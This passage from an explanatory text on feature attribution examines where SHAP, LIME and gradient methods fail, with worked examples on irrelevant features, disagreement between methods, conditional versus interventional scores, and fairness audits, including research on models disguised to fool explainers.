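3. Count how often the output rises.

Querying the model directly takes about 20,000 calls for ten features. An exact Shapley calculation covers 1,024 subsets of those features, which takes 102,400 calls with 100 rows of background data. Direct queries are therefore practical wherever SHAP is, at least for tabular data. An image has too many pixels to query one by one, but the radiologist can cover the label on a few hundred X-rays and see whether the estimated ages change.

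Random queries can miss behaviour confined to a narrow range. A sample of 2,000 draws will almost certainly find unusual output that occurs at 1 per cent of the values, but will miss it about 82 per cent of the time if it occurs at only one in ten thousand. Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed also creates off-distribution inputs, as SHAP's queries do, although the problem is less severe when the change is small.

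A query also describes the model, not the applicant's future. In another two years, her salary and savings will probably have changed too. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish an attribution from a causal effect. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. These associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and studies rarely state those assumptions. Changing an input does show a causal effect on the *model's output*, but the model alone can't be used to determine what would happen to a person who changed jobs or saved more.

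### A feature that plays no part in the prediction

A separate line of criticism is based on logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examined whether exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that they can, for models with any number of features from four up.

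They define relevance using *sufficient* sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

One of their Boolean functions, which they describe only in symbols, works like a burglar alarm. There are three sensors, each working (1) or down (0), and a main switch, on (1) or off (0). The alarm sounds when exactly one sensor is down and the switch is on. Suppose all three sensors are working and the switch is on, so the alarm is silent. The three working sensors are sufficient for silence, whether the switch is on or off. No other minimal set is sufficient, so the switch is irrelevant.

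Shapley values nevertheless give the switch the largest score, 0.17, against −0.12 for each sensor. The calculation averages over all 16 combinations of sensors and switch. The expected output depends on what is already known when the switch enters:

| Sensors already known to be working | Expected output before the switch is known | After it is known to be on | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
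| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to enter at each of these four points, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64. Only the last row matches the actual situation. In the other rows, at least one sensor's state is unknown, and learning that the switch is on makes an alarm more likely.

If any one of the sensors went down now, the alarm would go off, whereas turning off the switch would do nothing. A ranking by absolute SHAP score still puts the switch first, so it is wrong about what would change the output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree for which the ranking fails in the same way, and warns against taking the sign of an irrelevant feature's score to mean that the feature pushes towards a different prediction.

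The switch is still relevant in an ordinary sense, because if a sensor went down, the alarm would sound only because the switch was on. Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance covers the features that have to change to alter a prediction, but not those that have to stay the same for the change to work. Someone planning for a sensor failure needs to know about both. The Shapley score captures part of this dependence, but combines it with the situations in the other rows in a single number.

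A proof that some functions give an irrelevant feature a higher score than a relevant one doesn't show that such functions are common among trained models. For ten features, Huang and Marques-Silva's lower bound is about $2^{247}$ such functions, out of $2^{1024}$ Boolean functions in all. They call their bounds fairly loose, so the true share may be much larger, and they leave the frequency as a question for further research. They also report that NeurIPS rejected their paper in 2023, and they encourage readers to look at the public reviews.

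### The same fault in models with numerical outputs

Later work extended the critique beyond yes-or-no outputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each take the value 0 or 1. Whenever $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$.

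| | Shapley value | Output if this feature alone changes | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1.5 instead of 1 | yes |
| $x_2$ | 0.25 | still 1 | no |

The average output over the four combinations is 0.75. If $x_1$ enters first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If it enters after $x_2$, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0 and, by completeness, $x_2$ gets the remaining 0.25. A user who trusted these scores would conclude that only $x_2$ matters, when only $x_1$ does.

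This model jumps between a few values, unlike many real models, but Létoffé and colleagues also constructed a continuous version on real-valued features in which $x_1$ scores 0 and the irrelevant $x_2$ scores 0.5. That version is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Making a model smooth therefore does not prevent misleading scores, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would lead one to expect. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) also contains proofs for Boolean functions with any number of features from four up.

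### Corrected SHAP scores

Most of the proposed repairs keep Shapley's formula and replace the payoff $v(S)$. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) put forward several new payoffs, which correct some or all of the known faults, and studied how hard each is to compute. The version that Létoffé and colleagues now recommend uses the definition of a sufficient set:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

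For numerical outputs, the user chooses a tolerance $\delta$ and counts outputs within $\delta$ of the original as the same prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025) assigns importance to a feature when fixing it turns an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one. Political scientists measure a party's voting power similarly, by how often it turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

With this payoff, each working sensor in the alarm example scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant by the logical definition.

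With this correction, no score can be negative, because fixing more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient. The scores always add up to 1 instead of to a difference in output. An applicant can't learn from them whether more income would help or hurt. In the one-feature example, $\lvert z-0.5\rvert$ and $-\lvert z-0.5\rvert$ would both receive a score of 1 for small $\delta$.

The corrected scores also don't describe small changes. Features "guarantee the prediction" only if it holds for every value the other features could take, however far from their present values. Consider again the loan model $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$ and the applicant at $(2, 1)$. With $\delta = 0$, both features have to stay fixed to guarantee her score of 1.5, so each gets 1/2. But another year in her job would raise only $x_1$ and add nothing to her score. The corrected scores show which features must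 stay fixed to guarantee the prediction, so a user with the applicant's question would still need to query the model.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, on 50 predictions from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 from MNIST. They measured agreement on the top five features using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, and put most of the weight on the first three. The average overlap was 0.84 on the *iris* dataset, about 0.7 on another small dataset, between 0.3 and 0.4 on the *adult* income data, and 0.00 on MNIST. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools.

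That is too strong for the small datasets, although *iris* has only four features, so any two rankings of them overlap a good deal. On images of digits, which have far more features, two methods could broadly agree about which strokes matter and still choose different top pixels. The comparison shows that the rankings often differ, but the difference measures SHAP's error only if one already accepts the logical definition of relevance. Létoffé and colleagues do accept it and contend that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. The examples justify checking those conclusions, but they don't show how many would change.

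For complicated models, it takes too long to check every possible input to confirm that a set of features guarantees a prediction, so nuSHAP checks only a sample, which can be the training data. Suppose an applicant earns £31,417 and nobody else in the data earns exactly that. Fixing her income then leaves only her own record to check, so income alone counts as sufficient for her prediction even if the model ignores it. Grouping incomes into bands would reduce the problem, but the scores would then depend on where the bands begin and end.

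## Why do attributions for the same prediction differ?

Attribution methods can give conflicting reasons for the same prediction. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) use four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient is diabetic. The most important feature is a score for family history of diabetes under plain gradients, but glucose under SHAP. Body mass index counts against the diagnosis under SHAP, but in favour of it under LIME and integrated gradients.

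Attribution scores for the same prediction can differ because they come from different methods. They also depend on a method's settings and on how it treats correlated features. If someone retrains the model and gets the same prediction, the scores may still change because the new model reaches that prediction differently.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Twenty-four thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared, so they looked for conflicts in the top features, their order and their signs.

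Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks four features as income (+), debt (−), age (+), savings (+), and another ranks them as debt (−), income (−), savings (+), age (+). The first four measures use the top three features of each list, and the last two use all four features:

| Measure | What it calculates | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features in both lists | 0.67 |
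| Rank agreement | share in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share in both lists with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation of the two orders | 0.60 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

The same two explanations score anywhere from 0 to 0.67, so a claim that two methods "agree" means little without the measure.

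Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their datasets describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, with a label for whether the commercial algorithm COMPAS rated them high-risk. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods share, was somewhat higher than most other measures, but the researchers calculated it for the top five of only seven features. Any two lists of five share at least three features, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

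Agreement was worse on news articles, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored large segments of each picture or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored segments, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores barely changed, and for the data on defendants, they calculated exact Shapley values from all 128 subsets of features. The disagreements on the tabular data also followed a pattern. Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

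### Each method fits a different region

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, account for this pattern by showing that eight methods solve versions of the same problem. Each one approximates the model $f$ by a linear model $g$ around the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\ \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after that change. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in whether $g$ has to match the model's outputs or its derivatives. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and a baseline of zero, they give these scores:

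| Method | Inputs on which $g$ should match $f$ | Score of feature $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | noisy copies of $x$ | $w_i$ |
| Gradient | the same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | $w_i$ |
| Integrated gradients | copies of $x$ scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | $w_i x_i$ |
| Gradient × input | the same, as the factor approaches 1 | $w_i x_i$ |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | copies of $x$ with some features set to zero | $w_i x_i$ |

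Two attribution methods can rank features in opposite orders even when the model is linear. If the weights are 2 and 5 and the feature values are 3 and 1, gradients give $(2, 5)$ and gradient times input gives $(6, 5)$. Both are correct, because gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, while gradient times input measures how much each feature contributes to it.

A linear approximation of a nonlinear model fails somewhere. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem that however well a linear explanation fits one region, there is another region where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear model for the whole input space. For example, the job-tenure term of the earlier loan model is $\min(x_1, 1)$, with $x_1$ from 0 to 2 years. The flat line at 1 fits perfectly above one year but is wrong by 1 at zero. The line from the baseline at zero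 to an applicant at two years is right at both ends but wrong by 0.5 at one year. The best line for the whole range, $0.25 + 0.5x_1$, is off by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2 years, and no line has a smaller maximum error.

The theorem does not give the size of the errors for typical models, and for a linear model the bound is zero. Han and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on networks trained on life-expectancy and credit data. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with less change counting as better. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Which methods did best depended on the test, which is a reason to distrust any single pixel-flipping score as a general measure of faithfulness.

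For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model, such as gradients and SmoothGrad. These methods suit someone who wants to know how the output responds to a small change in a feature. They would be wrong for an insurer splitting a premium into parts, who needs each weight multiplied by its feature's value, $w_i x_i$.

### How practitioners choose

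Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or publication date, almost a third were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

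Choosing by intuition rewards plausibility rather than faithfulness, so an analyst would reject the one explanation that exposed a model's reliance on patient ID.

The paper reports that 86 per cent of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving conflicts. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. A sample this small supports the claim that practitioners lack a common procedure, but not a precise percentage.

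*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. This changes the model as well as its explanations, and agreement does not show that the explanations are right. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients give identical scores on any additive model when they use the same single baseline, yet either method's scores can be no better than guessing for predicting the effect of a small change in the input.

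### Settings within one method

In the earlier loan example, changing only LIME's kernel width moved the job-tenure score from 0.02 to 0.31. LIME also draws its variants at random, so two runs with the same settings can disagree. Suppose two words have true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04, each word is present in half the variants, and the linear model's estimate of the output is typically off by 0.1. If all variants count equally and the errors behave like random noise, the standard error of a coefficient is about $2 \times 0.1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ variants. With 100 variants, LIME ranks the two words in the wrong order 36 per cent of the time. With 3,000, the number Krishna and colleagues used for tabular data, this falls to about 3 per cent.

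More samples remove this noise but do not change the effect of the kernel width. Holding back some variants to test the fit is standard in machine learning, but Han and colleagues know of no LIME program that does this. The linear model can therefore overfit a small sample, and the user gets no warning.

The choice of background data can reverse the sign of a SHAP value, even without sampling noise. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income and an applicant earns £40,000. If the background consists of all applicants, who earn £35,000 on average, the SHAP value for her income is +10. If it consists only of approved applicants, who average £48,000, the value is −16. The prediction is the same both times, but her income raises it relative to the average for all applicants and lowers it relative to the average for those who got loans.

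The background can also lead to different scores for features that the model treats identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss an example by Sundararajan and Najmi in which $f = x_1 + x_2$ and each feature is 1 or 2. If 90 per cent of people have $x_1 = 2$ but only 10 per cent have $x_2 = 2$, the input $(2, 2)$ gets scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi considered this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the rarer value contributes more to the difference between this output and the average. Their defence is sound if the user asked for a comparison with the average, but a screen labelled only "importance" does not make clear that the scores are such a comparison.

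### Two features that are always equal

Correlated features raise a harder problem. SHAP usually fills in unknown features from the background data without regard to the known ones, which makes it *interventional*. *Conditional* SHAP draws them only from cases that match the known features:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

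As Sarpong and Commey note, the two are guaranteed to match only when the features are independent.

Suppose a lender records whether an applicant's monthly income is above average (feature 1) and whether her annual income is (feature 2). The two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. One model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Another outputs feature 2 and ignores feature 1. For an applicant at $(1, 1)$, the payoffs and scores are:

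| Known features | Reads 1: interventional | Reads 1: conditional | Reads 2: interventional | Reads 2: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** | **(0, 0.5)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

For the model that reads only feature 1, conditional SHAP still gives feature 2 an attribution of 0.25. Learning feature 2 first raises the model's expected output from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5, because feature 2 reveals feature 1. If feature 1 is already known, feature 2 adds nothing. The attribution is the average of these two gains.

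Interventional SHAP gives that feature zero, but it has to run the model on $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which match no real applicant. The two models give the same output for every real applicant, so the difference between the attributions $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ comes entirely from the models' outputs on these off-distribution inputs.

### The case for interventional scores

Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among income, age and debt in the outside world. To measure one input's effect, an analyst should therefore set it by hand and leave the others at their usual distribution, which gives the interventional payoff. The correlation between monthly and annual income then no longer matters, because changing one column does not alter the other.

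Janzing and colleagues use the model above, which uses only feature 1, to show that a feature can have a nonzero conditional score even when the model does not depend on it, a point they credit to earlier work by Sundararajan and Najmi. They therefore consider Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of the payoff wrong and the interventional approximation to it correct, and they warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

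### The case for conditional scores

The opposing argument is that attribution scores can depend on how the model behaves on artificial inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to predict "dog" when a picture contains many random black pixels. If SHAP blacks out pixels to represent missing features, its scores for a photograph of a dog may depend strongly on this tendency, even though real photographs never trigger it.

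In the two-feature case, the model $3x_1 - 2x_2$ also gives every real applicant the same output as the other two models, but its interventional scores at $(1, 1)$ are $(1.5, -1)$. Larger weights of opposite sign that still sum to 1 would give larger scores without changing any real decision. A developer could exploit this to hide which features a model uses. Conditional scores stay at $(0.25, 0.25)$ for all of these models.

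*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for conditional scores on these grounds and offers two ways to compute them. One trains a second model to fill in missing features realistically, and the other trains a second model to predict the payoff directly. Errors in this second model can affect the scores, so two analysts who both choose conditional SHAP may still get different answers.

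Rawal and colleagues want explanations to change when a model uses a different internal mechanism, but to stay the same when two models differ only on off-distribution inputs. These requirements conflict in the two-feature case, where the models use different columns but their outputs differ only on off-distribution inputs. AXE, the test Rawal and colleagues propose, measures how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output from similar real cases. For the model that uses feature 1, feature 2 also predicts the output perfectly, so an explanation that names feature 2 would get a full score even though the model doesn't use it.

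*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third payoff, which uses knowledge of how the features affect one another. Suppose feature 1 causes feature 2. The scores are then $(0.25, 0.25)$ for the model that reads feature 2, because changing feature 1 would change feature 2 and therefore the output. They are $(0.5, 0)$ for the model that reads feature 1. The method can separate direct and indirect effects, but the scores will be wrong if the analyst gets the causal direction wrong.

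The choice depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who wants to know which columns a program reads needs interventional scores, because conditional scores can't distinguish the two models. An analyst can use conditional scores to see which facts about applicants are associated with the model's outputs, which depends on the data as well as the model. If faithful means reflecting what the model computes, interventional scores are more faithful in this example. With a complicated model, however, they also reflect outputs that nobody has trained or tested it to produce.

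### Retraining the model

A lender who retrained on the two equal columns could get either the model that uses feature 1 or the model that uses feature 2, because the data favour neither. If retraining changed which model the lender got, the two features' interventional scores would swap, even with the same attribution method and settings. Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a *Rashomon set*.

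Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one feature a higher importance than another, the ranking does too.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP, which concerns sums.

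The theorem assumes that for any two correlated features, some trained model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep it first for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them.

How much this matters therefore depends mostly on whether real training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues describe how it can happen in gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on income, it also captures most of the signal in a correlated feature such as the debt-to-income ratio. Later trees gain little by splitting on that feature, so income looks far more important. With another random seed, the first tree may split on the debt-to-income ratio instead.

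Their formula for two features with correlation $\rho$ predicts that the favored feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the other, which is 5.26 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio was only 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep, so the effect is real but much smaller than the formula predicts. In a random forest, where each tree trains separately, they expect the ratio to approach 1 as the number of trees grows.

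They also claim that ranking two correlated features amounts to a coin flip. This is true only if the features are interchangeable both in the data and in training, which is a much stronger condition than correlation. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.5, the order flipped between models 50 per cent of the time when both features had the same effect on the outcome, 19 per cent when the effects differed by 0.1, and never when they differed by 0.2. The results conflict at a correlation of 0.9, where one table gives a flip rate of 48 per cent for a difference of 0.2 and a later table gives zero.

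Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They consider this figure conservative because the survey had limited power to detect instability. But the percentage counts datasets, not pairs of features, so it doesn't show how much of a typical ranking would change.

The paper is a preprint from May 2026 by three independent researchers. They checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This check makes an error in the core deduction unlikely, but it does not establish that the assumptions fit real models or that the experiments are sound. The paper also misreports the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties. The core result is reliable because it is simple, but the experimental figures need independent replication.

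Caraker and colleagues claim that the impossibility also holds for conditional SHAP when features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. The two equal columns are an exception, because conditional SHAP gives $(0.25, 0.25)$ for both models and neither column ranks higher for any model. Their experiments don't settle what happens at lower correlations, because the researchers used the interventional mode of a SHAP software package, which they acknowledge is not an exact test of conditional scores.

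To remedy this, they give up completeness. They train models with different seeds, average the absolute SHAP values and report a tie where the models disagree. They say that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1 per cent of comparisons flip. For the two equal columns, averaging the interventional scores of both models gives $(0.25, 0.25)$, the same as conditional SHAP gives for either model alone.

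Attributions averaged over models trained on the same data describe what training tends to produce, but a lender deploys one model. If that model uses only monthly income, and a clerk has entered an applicant's monthly income wrongly, the averaged scores would divide the credit between monthly income and a column that played no part in the decision on her application.

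## Can an attribution show that a model does not use race or sex?

An attribution of zero for race or sex does not show that a model treats people fairly. The law forbids basing certain decisions on these *protected features*, but a model can sort people by race without using a race column, because other features, such as postcode, can act as a *proxy* by carrying the same information. A developer can also build a model that bases its decisions on race even though LIME and SHAP give race a low score. An auditor therefore needs evidence other than the explanation, and much of it has to come from the model's decisions.

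### A zero for race and a postcode that tracks it

Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Eighty per cent of group A live in the north of the city, compared with 20 per cent of group B. The model approves everyone in the north, rejects everyone in the south and does not take race as an input. It therefore approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

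Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, while conditional SHAP uses only records that match them. They give these scores:

| Applicant | Interventional: race | Interventional: postcode | Conditional: race | Conditional: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Group B, north | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| Group A, south | 0 | −0.5 | 0.15 | −0.65 |
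| Group B, south | 0 | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

Interventional SHAP's scores of zero for race are correct about the program, since changing an applicant's race in the data would not change the output. Conditional SHAP gives race a score because learning that someone belongs to group A raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8. Race adds nothing if the postcode is already known, so its score is the average of 0.3 and 0, which is 0.15. A 60-point gap in approval rates therefore produces a fairly small score for race and a much larger one for postcode.

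Redlining is the US term for refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that conditional scores can help to diagnose it, while interventional methods never credit a feature the model doesn't use. But the common tools don't compute the conditional scores needed here. Kernel SHAP is interventional in practice. TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees, can estimate conditional expectations, but the trees hold no information about features outside the model, so it can't score race if the lender has left it out.

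Conditional scores also depend on which columns the auditor includes. In the earlier example of two equal features, two columns that always match got 0.25 each. With ten such columns, each would get 0.05, although the model's decisions would be the same. If one of the ten is race, its score falls from 0.25 to 0.05 only because the data contain more proxies. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could differ in this way.

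Even a conditional score of zero can be misleading. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove that in a linear model whose features are all independent, the protected feature scores zero for everyone exactly when the model's output is independent of it. They also give a counterexample showing that this need not hold when features are related. The model's output depends only on a feature that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected feature is its square, so one group has the values −1 and 1 and the other has −2 and 2. Both groups average zero, so learning someone's group doesn't change the expected output. The protected feature therefore scores zero under both versions of SHAP, even though the output isn't independent of it.

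The two groups can still get very different decisions. If the output equals the feature and the lender approves anyone above 1.5, half of the second group gets a loan and nobody in the first group does. In this case, the auditor could detect the disparity by attributing the decision instead of the score. The conditional attribution for group membership is then 0.125 for members of the second group and −0.125 for members of the first. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same counterexample to conclude that the protected feature's Shapley values alone cannot prove equal outcomes.

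An attribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, either. In a two-feature example from Létoffé and colleagues, the only feature that could change the output on its own had a Shapley value of zero.

### Comparing attributions between groups

Mougan and colleagues propose checking whether the attributions of all the other features differ between groups. They call a model's treatment equal if the distribution of its attributions is independent of the protected feature. To test this, they train a second model to predict each person's group from the attributions. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the postcode example, the interventional score for postcode is 0.5 for most of group A and −0.5 for most of group B, and the AUC is 0.8.

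Requiring attributions to have the same distribution in both groups is stricter than requiring equal outcomes. Shapley values add up to the output minus a constant, so if they have the same distribution in both groups, the outputs must too. But outputs can have the same distribution when attributions don't. Suppose a credit score adds points for income and savings. One group tends to have high income and low savings, the other has the opposite pattern, and their total scores have the same distribution. Approval rates are then equal, but a second model could easily tell the groups apart by their attributions.

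Mougan and colleagues count a model like this as treating the groups unequally, which is debatable because the model applies the same rule to everyone and the difference lies in the applicants' finances. Their test is better understood as a way to find which features affect the groups differently. Someone still has to judge whether those differences are acceptable. An AUC near 0.5 does not prove that there are no differences, since the second model may be too weak to find them.

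### Models built to look innocent

In all these examples, the lender has nothing to hide. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied the dishonest case in *Fairwashing*, a term they define as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. The best-known demonstration of fairwashing with attributions is *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020).

To explain one decision, LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model on artificial records, many of which don't resemble real data. The scores therefore largely reflect the model's output on these records. If that output doesn't depend on race, race gets a low score, even if it alone determines the decision about every real person.

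Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets that researchers often use to study discrimination:

- COMPAS describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 51.4 per cent of them African American, and labels each as at high or low risk of reoffending.
- Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities and records whether each has an above-median rate of violent crime. The protected feature is the white share of the population.
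- German Credit holds 1,000 loan applicants, 69 per cent of them men, each labelled a good or bad customer.

For each dataset, the researchers started with a model that decided purely by race or, for German Credit, purely by sex. They then built disguised versions meant to make an explainer point to a harmless feature, here called a decoy. On the held-out tenth of the data, they measured how often the protected feature was no longer ranked first in the explanation. They also checked how often the disguised model's decisions matched the original model's.

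| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one decoy: protected feature lost first place | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy: protected feature lost first place | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two decoys: protected feature lost first place | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Decisions matching the biased model, LIME version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions matching the biased model, SHAP version | 91% | 75% | 80% |

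LIME almost completely failed to reveal the disguised model's use of the protected feature. For one defendant, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42, while the decisions on the held-out cases did not change. The protected feature appeared in second or third place only about as often as any other feature. Changing LIME's kernel width made no difference to the result, so an auditor could not have exposed the disguise that way.

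Race was harder to hide in SHAP explanations. With one decoy, it was still the top feature for about 100 of the roughly 617 held-back defendants, and for about 200 with two decoys. Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker result with two decoys to completeness, because when no single feature accounts for the total, SHAP tends to spread it over several features, including race. Counting race as hidden whenever it is not the top feature is also a lenient standard. In their example of a disguised SHAP explanation, the score for race is much smaller than before but has not disappeared.

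In their introduction, however, Slack and colleagues write that the explanations did not flag the protected feature as important for any of the test cases. The SHAP figures support only a weaker, though still serious, claim that in most cases an auditor who looked at just the top-ranked feature would have missed a model that decided by race or sex.

Disguising the biased model to deceive SHAP also changed a quarter of its decisions on Communities and Crime. Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the experiments in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) and found less change on that dataset. When the disguise was aimed at SHAP, 97 to 99 per cent of decisions still matched the biased model's, although on German Credit only 83 per cent did.

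Models that decide by race alone are an extreme case, and researchers built all of these. The results show that such concealment is possible, but they don't show that any company practises it. Gradient-based saliency maps and surrogate models, which are simple models trained to imitate a complicated one, have shown similar weaknesses.

Even if nobody designed the model to deceive, its SHAP score for race may be too low or too high, because SHAP scores depend partly on the model's outputs for unrealistic records.

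### Can an auditor detect the disguise?

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, studied surrogate models that make an unfair model look fairer than it is. The surrogates also fitted cases other than those they were meant to explain, and they could transfer from one unfair model to another. The researchers therefore expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice, and an auditor can't count on new cases to expose a misleading explanation.

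Carmichael and Scheirer are more optimistic about LIME and SHAP. They assume an auditor who can submit records and see only the final decisions. The auditor also holds a set of real, representative records, and first learns how the model decides on those. For any other record, the method finds the most similar real ones and compares their decisions with the new one. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ the typical distance to neighbours with the opposite decision, the record's score is

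$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

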